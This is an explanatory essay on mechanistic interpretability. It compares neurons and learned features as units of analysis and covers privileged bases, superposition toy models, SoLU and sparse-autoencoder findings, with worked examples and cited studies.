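# Features rather than neurons as the unit of analysis in interpretability

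## Why does understanding a network require a unit, and why begin with neurons?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which people try to reverse engineer trained neural networks, much as a programmer might work out what a piece of software does without its source code. A trained network is defined by a very large collection of numbers. To explain what those numbers do, a researcher has to describe the network in parts, and it isn't obvious which parts to use. The oldest candidate is the single neuron. The main alternative is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Most researchers in the field think a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations.

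A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs are the layer's activations, and each position in the output list is a neuron.

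A layer of n neurons therefore produces a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons. Each neuron is itself a direction, with zero weight on the others, but almost all directions combine more than one neuron. In a layer of two neurons, (1, 0) is the first neuron by itself, while (0.6, 0.8) mixes both. An activation of (3, 4) has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the mixed direction.

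Most language models are transformers, which interpretability researchers generally describe using the framework in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An embedding turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. MLP (feedforward) layers work on each position separately and usually have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Both kinds of layer read from the stream through one linear map and write back through another. "Neuron" here means a single MLP activation, measured just after the nonlinearity. The vector of these activations is different from the MLP output, which the layer then writes to the stream, and the difference matters when researchers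 compare units for tracing circuits.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of some units and the weights that connect them. In one of its examples, from an image classifier, a car-detecting neuron uses earlier units to detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. That description makes sense only because someone already knows what the earlier units respond to.

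### From code to variables

Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic makes the fullest argument that understanding a network depends on such units in an informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The essay starts from the size of the input space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a 28-by-28 grid of black and white pixels has about 10^236 possible settings, so nobody can understand a vision model by checking what it does to each input. Olah was once invested in considering only realistic inputs, but he points out that this still leaves a huge number of dimensions, because an arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by studying only what happens near one particular input, but neither approach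 explains the whole function.

Programmers who reverse engineer software face the same explosion of possible inputs. They get past it by reading the code, which is a finite description of the program's behaviour over all inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but there may be hundreds of billions of them.

However, a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. A reverse engineer gets no variable names, and has to work out how the program's memory divides into variables before working out what each one holds. In Olah's analogy, parameters correspond to instructions and activations to memory. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so you can't interpret the weight until you can interpret both activations. But a layer's activations form a high-dimensional vector, which is again too large to understand as a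 whole, so it has to be broken into pieces that a person can understand separately. Olah allows an exception for some networks, such as attention-only transformers, where linearity lets a researcher describe everything in terms of inputs and outputs.

Olah thinks a network can only be understood by dividing it into variables. Many people's first instinct is to look for larger modules, which he thinks would also help. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but one whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables would be far harder.

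This argument concerns what understanding requires, and it doesn't guarantee that a given network can meet the requirement. The analogy with computer memory is weakest on that point, because programmers and chip designers arranged memory for their own convenience, while nobody arranged a network's activations. The argument also doesn't establish that the pieces are neurons.

### Cars, cats and the definition of a feature

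Olah considers several definitions of a feature. The easy one is a meaningful property that a person could put into words and that the network encodes as a direction, but this excludes anything humans don't understand. Olah prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation decomposes into, which is vaguer but doesn't depend on human concepts. Under another definition, a property counts as a feature if it would get its own neuron in an ideal version of the network with neurons to spare.

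Some researchers are more permissive and call any function of the input a feature. Olah's objection is that any mixture of features then counts as a feature as well. A car detector seems to track something real about the world, whereas a "car and cat detector" looks like an arbitrary combination, and a good definition ought to tell them apart. (*Zoom In* had itself defined a feature as a scalar function of the input, with "meaningful feature" as a separate term for the interesting cases.)

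The hard part is finding a criterion that distinguishes features from other directions. Linear algebra doesn't supply one, since the sum of a car direction and a cat direction is also a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a working definition in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly circular. It is also awkward to apply, because what counts as a feature of one network depends on a larger network that may not exist.

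Researchers still use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the things they call features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two senses that people often conflate, the component inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and the property it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Much of the dispute over units concerns the first sense, because two researchers can agree that a network represents curves but disagree about which components represent them.

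### Features in principle, neurons in practice

The Circuits thread, a series of articles that the online journal Distill began publishing in 2020, set out to study an image classifier called InceptionV1 "neuron by neuron". The model has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to attempt this. The thread's opening essay, *Zoom In*, already claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions. Olah and colleagues add that they often find it most helpful to talk about individual neurons, though other combinations of neurons sometimes work better. Neurons are a practical place to start because the architecture determines a finite list of them, while researchers have to find useful directions.

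The approach worked very well for some neurons, most notably a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they optimised an image from scratch to excite one, curves appeared. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected angle, and it responded to synthetic curves but only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. As they rotated an image, the neuron's response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond.

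The other three arguments come from the weights. A curve detector's incoming weights can be read as a procedure. Earlier, cruder curve detectors excite it when they find a matching tangent at points along the curve, and those for opposing orientations inhibit it. Its outgoing weights lead to units for circles, spirals and other curved things. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand to follow this procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

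That is much stronger evidence than a set of images that excite a neuron, because the account predicts what the weights should look like. Olah and colleagues concede that it doesn't rule out the neuron also responding to some rare second stimulus. Curve detectors are also an easy case, because they are in an early layer and have a simple geometric meaning. Similar detectors appear in other vision models, including AlexNet and VGG19, though Olah and colleagues call their evidence for such universality anecdotal.

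*Zoom In* also describes neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. It is more or less a real example of the "car and cat detector" that Olah later refused to call a feature. *Zoom In* calls such neurons polysemantic and attributes them to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. They make circuits much harder to analyse, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships that nobody can consider individually.

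### Privileged bases

Olah explains that features can line up with neurons, despite the many other directions available, because activation functions act on one neuron at a time. This encourages training to put a feature on a neuron. In the computing analogy, programmers have a similar reason to keep related information within a byte, since processors have operations that act on bytes. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions.

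A two-neuron example shows the asymmetry. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees instead gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The effect of ReLU on a point therefore depends on the choice of axes.

A purely linear step does not depend on any particular choice of coordinates. Suppose a layer reads a vector x through a matrix W. If we replace x by Rx, where R is any rotation, and W by WRᵀ, the layer computes WRᵀRx, which still equals Wx. The same appears to be true of the transformer's residual stream, because every layer reads from it and writes to it linearly. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices around it would change its coordinates but not the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore class MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual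 stream and MLP outputs as having none.

A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron is interpretable, but doesn't guarantee that it is. Neuron 4e:55, for example, is not, even though it sits in a layer with ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats privilege as a minimal condition and usually reserves the word "neuron" for axes that meet it.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, found that activation functions directly create privileged bases and that representations tend to align with them, even when they differ from the standard basis. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) cites a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found individual neurons no more interpretable than random directions. Both findings can be true because alignment with an axis and interpretability are separate properties.

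### The axes of the residual stream

The theory predicts that no individual coordinate of the residual stream should stand out, but some do. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all of them, with roughly 1/√d of its size on each of d coordinates. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates, so a feature of size 20 should have contributed about 0.6 to a typical coordinate. Instead, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that at some point exceeded 6.

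To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of their average second power. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. Features that point in random directions should add up to something close to a bell curve across the coordinates. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and after a random rotation of the same activations it fell almost exactly to 3. (The test works in one direction only. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.)

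Next they tested possible causes. LayerNorm, a normalisation step, treats coordinates individually to a small extent, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't, but the extreme values remained. Rounding error in the computer's arithmetic might favour certain axes, so they rotated the finished model, and its performance barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well as the original and had a stream kurtosis of about 3, so a transformer doesn't need the favoured axes to work.

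That left Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train transformers. Adam scales each weight's update using running averages kept for that weight, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored, unlike those of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam was the cause but said they hadn't proved it.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the missing comparison on versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam averages them, then rotates the update back. Most of their runs used a normalisation with one shared scale and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

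| Optimizer | Normalisation | Softmax | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared scale | modified | 140.0 |
| RMSProp (a relative of Adam) | one shared scale | modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared scale | modified | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | one shared scale | modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared scale | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 |
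| OrthoAdam | one shared scale | ordinary | 323.0 |

The first five rows are strong evidence that Adam causes extreme values, although the SGD models needed eight times as much training. The last two rows suggest that Adam isn't the only cause, because extreme values return under an optimizer that doesn't favour the axes when LayerNorm or the ordinary softmax is restored. The 2023 experiment removed LayerNorm but kept Adam, so it shows that LayerNorm isn't necessary for the effect, but not whether it can contribute. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports similar results in a small image classifier without attention, where Adam gave higher kurtosis than SGD and normalisation layers raised it further.

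But kurtosis measures how large the values are, and a coordinate can be huge without meaning anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer, since the same ones are large whatever the input. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for meaning more directly, in 12 language models. In one experiment they matched each coordinate of one model's stream to the most similar coordinate in another model, checked the match on held-out sentences, and repeated the process after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is tiny but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also did better, on average, at matching linguistic properties and the brain activity of people reading the same sentences.

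A rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes in every model, usually by a wide margin. So the stream's individual coordinates have some meaning, mostly acquired during training, but someone who reads them one at a time will miss much of what the stream represents.

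## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

The leading explanation is still superposition, which *Zoom In* proposed as the cause of neurons like its cat-and-car detector. When features outnumber dimensions, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and some neurons have to contribute to several features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to earlier studies of word embeddings.

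A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features represented by nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of about 0.31. If two neighbouring features both have a value of 1, a reading along the first direction gives about 1.31 instead of 1. A network can tolerate errors like this if its features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

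### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so it's hard to check whether they are in superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by making up the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero most of the time, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to rebuild it:

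h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. The vector b holds learned biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature and added up over all inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the model learns the m most important features and ignores the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain this by adapting an older result about linear networks, in which the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

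Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left term, the feature benefit, shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The right term, the interference, grows when two directions overlap. Once a linear model represents as many features as it has dimensions, the interference from adding another feature always outweighs the benefit.

The ReLU makes some interference harmless. Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The output for feature j is then ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). If the two directions point away from each other, the number inside is negative and the ReLU correctly outputs zero. A slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, although it shrinks the correct outputs a little. Harmful interference mostly comes from inputs with several active features, which become rarer as the features become sparser.

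In one experiment, a model had to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, training gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension, and is easy to work by hand. Each feature is independently active with probability p, and an active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The arithmetic here is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.

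One option is to store both features with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exact unless both features are active. When both are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

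The alternative is to keep one feature and always predict the mean of the other, p/2. The loss is then the variance of that other feature, p/3 − p²/4.

Superposition gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 from sharing the dimension and about 0.031 from dropping a feature, which is about nine times as much.

The 4/7 crossover compares only two fixed strategies. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found another solution, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. It appears when the features are dense and both important, and it makes each output the average of the two features. In the example above, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature, so it doesn't move the crossover. Intermediate weights might still give a lower loss than all three strategies.

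In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a variant in which an active feature always equals 1. As the two features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never accounts for more than half of either feature's variance. So a researcher can't conclude from a linear probe's poor score that a feature is absent.

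### Phase changes and shapes

Elhage and colleagues mapped this two-feature case by training models across a grid, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. The second feature was either ignored, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. They call this a phase change. Each way of storing the features has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best W jumps from one arrangement to another. However, McGrath's exact solution shows that some of the transitions are smooth.

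Larger models produced surprisingly regular shapes. To describe them, the paper defines the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. Each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature at a corner of an equilateral triangle scores 2/3. When Elhage and colleagues gave a model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions like these. They thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was specific to the toy model.

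Correlations between features also affect the arrangement. Features that tend to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room, and features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions. So the features that share a dimension aren't a random selection, which makes polysemantic neurons harder to spot. If the selection were random, researchers could spot them by checking whether the same combinations turned up in a second network.

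### From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

So far the toy model has no neurons in the strict sense, because its hidden layer has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues created a privileged basis by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer too, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The new model had ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each level of sparsity they showed, they trained it 1,000 times and examined the run with the lowest loss.

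| Chance that a feature is active | Features represented | What the five neurons did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | Each had one feature |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | Three had one feature each, two shared three |
| 0.12 | 7 | One had one feature, four shared six |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 8 | All were polysemantic |
| 0.04 or less | 10 | Each feature was a pair of neurons |

When features were dense, the activation function put each feature on its own neuron, as the privileged-basis argument predicts. As features became sparser, the benefit of storing more of them outweighed the pressure to give each its own neuron.

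Elhage and colleagues point out that this model doesn't need the hidden ReLU, and that training bypasses it when possible. They therefore set a task that does need one, computing the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way. They trained 40 neurons on 100 features and saw the same progression, from entirely monosemantic neurons when features were dense to highly polysemantic ones when each feature was active a thousandth of the time. This network computed on features in superposition as well as storing them.

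At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights. Such a neuron seems to respond to only one feature if you inspect only its strongest activations. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models.

### How much of this applies to real networks?

Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guess that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons will probably carry over, but they are much less sure about the geometry.

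That caution seems right, because the experiment assumes that the features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, and its loss rewards the model for recovering every one of them. Training does find superposition under these conditions, which wasn't obvious beforehand, but the experiment doesn't test whether a language model's features have those properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

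Real models provide some indirect evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 theory by Liu and others, which predicts that under strong superposition a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as its width m grows. The fitted exponent in open-weight language models was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But the theory treats each token as a feature and covers only the final matrix that converts activations into predictions, so the result is limited evidence about the intermediate layers.

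The evidence on computation is weaker. Shi and colleagues also recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute a ReLU for each of 100 features. Later researchers found that its advantage disappeared when they removed a linear term accidentally included in the task. When trained on the corrected task with squared error, such a network computed the ReLU for half the features and ignored the rest. It did spread all 100 across the neurons when the loss penalized large errors more heavily. So whether training produces this kind of computation depends on the task and the loss, even when the features are sparse.

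### Three ways out, and an attempt at the first

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposes three ways to deal with the problem. Developers could train models without superposition. Researchers could take an ordinary model and search for an "overcomplete" set of directions, one with more directions than dimensions. Or they could combine the two by training models in which that search is easier.

A penalty on hidden activations easily removes superposition in the toy model, but it raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected the increase to be large in a language model with a fixed number of neurons. They had some hope for mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of their neurons on each input. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so fewer features would have to share a neuron.

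Many of the same researchers had already tried to design more interpretable neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x). Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. SoLU therefore leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This means it weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature represented by a single neuron.

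To find out whether this helped, three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they had a minute or two to look at around 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly and decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons looked interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. At 64 layers the difference was smaller, 42% compared with 33%.

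Models that used SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after the activation function restored normal performance and kept most of the apparent gain in interpretability, but it also seems to have allowed superposition again. LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, so when SoLU has shrunk a whole vector, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The denominator of the softmax cancels out, and the model behaves exactly as if its activation function were x · exp(x).

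Elhage and colleagues suspected that features not aligned with neurons were getting through as small activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but he found the difference striking.

The team took the loss and recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. I would expect that pattern if superposition were useful and LayerNorm restored it, but LayerNorm may also have helped by making training more stable, which was why they first added it. They later lost confidence in the ratings as well. A neuron can be monosemantic when it fires strongly and still respond to many different things when it fires weakly, so ratings based on the strongest examples may be higher for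 a model whose features are only harder to see.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The Anthropic team eventually gave up trying to make models without superposition.

An example with a single neuron that is either on or off helps explain why one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, each equally often, and each predicts a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

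If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but can't distinguish the other three tokens, so its loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the options to two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss because halving the number of possible tokens every time reduces uncertainty more on average than identifying A a quarter of the time.

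There is no superposition here, since nothing downstream can recover whether the input contained A or B. The result depends on the loss function. Under squared error, both strategies have a loss of exactly 1/2, and Bricken and colleagues note that models trained that way need not have the problem. That may be why Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer could make toy models monosemantic with little or no increase in loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture wouldn't produce a fully monosemantic language model. An example with one neuron and four features is weak evidence for this by itself, but their experiments also supported it.

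Neurons can become polysemantic in other ways too:

- **Rotation.** Put two features on two neurons and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and there are only two of them. Activation functions discourage this, but only weakly if the features rarely occur together.
- **Accidents of training.** Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others on networks with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and regularisation can keep them there.
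- **Useful mixtures.** A layer can compute the product xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Neurons that help with the first square respond when either x or y is large, and look polysemantic to someone who thinks of x and y as the features.
- **Codes without linear features.** A network might memorise arbitrary data in something like a dense binary code, in which no direction has a meaning of its own. The known constructions are probably too delicate for ordinary training to find, but less extreme nonlinear codes are possible.

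A neuron might also track a single concept that people don't recognise. Someone who had never heard of entropy could easily mistake an entropy detector for a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases. This explanation probably doesn't fit the cat-and-car detector, given the images that excite it.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Their relative contributions matter because the causes call for different remedies. If the features are merely rotated, researchers need to find the right rotation. If they are in superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation is enough and researchers need a larger set of directions. If a neuron has merged A with B, as in the four-feature example, no analysis of its activations can separate them. Bricken and colleagues mainly pursued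 the superposition hypothesis, using a sparse autoencoder to look for the larger set of directions.

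## What did SAE features show that neurons hid, and are they real units?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, which it picks from a long learned list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a value for every direction on the list:

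fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

A decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its value and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights W, the biases b and c, and the directions to minimise this loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the value of each active unit, and λ sets its weight. Every dᵢ has length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long. Each learned unit is called an SAE feature and is a candidate for a feature of the network.

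The list has more directions than there are neurons, to allow for superposition. This means the same vector can be written in many ways, and the penalty determines which one the SAE favours. Suppose an SAE has learned five directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and x has length 1 and lies along one of them. The SAE can rebuild x exactly from that direction with a value of 1, or from the two neighbouring directions with values of about 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the first and about 3.24λ for the second.

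Algorithms more powerful than SAEs exist for finding features in activations, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover features that the network itself couldn't. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it can do roughly what an MLP layer can do.

### Arabic script in a 512-neuron layer

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the model's MLP activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples.

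One of the 4,096 features fires on Arabic script, which is also used to write Farsi and Urdu. This script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The feature misses some Arabic script, such as the prefix "al-", on which it sometimes doesn't fire when another Arabic feature does.

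Anyone who read this model neuron by neuron would almost certainly have missed the Arabic script feature. The feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. Arabic script appears only once among the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron, across all neurons. The neuron whose activity best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

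Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and trained a separate SAE on it. One of the new features had a 0.91 activation correlation with the original Arabic feature. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The Arabic feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* was chosen partly because a simple program can recognise Arabic script, so it is weak evidence about the typical feature. To assess typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activations, which avoids the weakness in the earlier SoLU ratings. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The scores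 are one author's judgment, but the gap is very large.

An automated test showed a smaller gap between features and neurons. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to predict which output tokens the unit would make more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Other groups got similar results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), working in parallel on a six-layer model, found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons. Neel Nanda repeated the main result on an open one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, that only 4% of the features were well explained by a single neuron and 92% needed more than ten.

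How much of the layer the features explain is harder to measure. Replacing the MLP activations with the output of the 4,096-feature SAE raises the model's loss by 21% as much as replacing them with zeros does, so Bricken and colleagues say the SAE recovers 79% of the loss. With 131,072 features, the figure was 94.5%. They advise taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt" because they expect a long tail of rare features, where each further gain takes more and more features. Some of the features that contribute to the score may also not be interpretable.

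An SAE can score highly even with no more features than the residual stream has dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 768 features on GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, and it recovered 91.5%. It recovered 87.6% when the baseline was average activations instead of zeros.

### Would a random network give the same features?

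An SAE is trained on a network's activations, which reflect the input text as well as what the network has learned. Arabic script is rare and distinctive in the training data, so an SAE might find a feature for it regardless of what the network had learned.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether SAE features reflect what the model learned or only the text it was given. They shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

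Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, seem to have found the opposite. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random weights of the same mean and variance. A language model then explained a sample of 100 features from each SAE and used each explanation to identify tokens on which the feature fired. In the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise scored close to chance.

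The two results are compatible, because a feature that fires only on the token "file" is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The gap in explanation scores was also larger in small models, which fits the one-layer result. So simple and abstract features can both get high automated scores, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

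A random network can get sparse structure from its input. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions, then a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse list. Heap and colleagues think random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, and leave open which effect matters more.

A feature's effects on the model's output are better evidence that it belongs to the network, because the SAE isn't trained on that output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. When they held features at high values, the model's text changed to match. Correlations in the data can't explain these effects, which depend on how the rest of the network uses the feature's direction. But the effects don't prove that the direction is a single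 unit, since pushing along the sum of a car direction and a cat direction would presumably produce more of both.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B model but kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. One such SAE explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an unrestricted one. For another SAE design, the automated interpretability score was 0.88 with the restriction and 0.90 without it. The restriction still leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned, and explained variance fell to 58% when the directions were completely frozen. Even so, SAEs whose directions stay this close to random score nearly as well as unrestricted ones, so these scores can't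 establish that an SAE has found the network's own directions.

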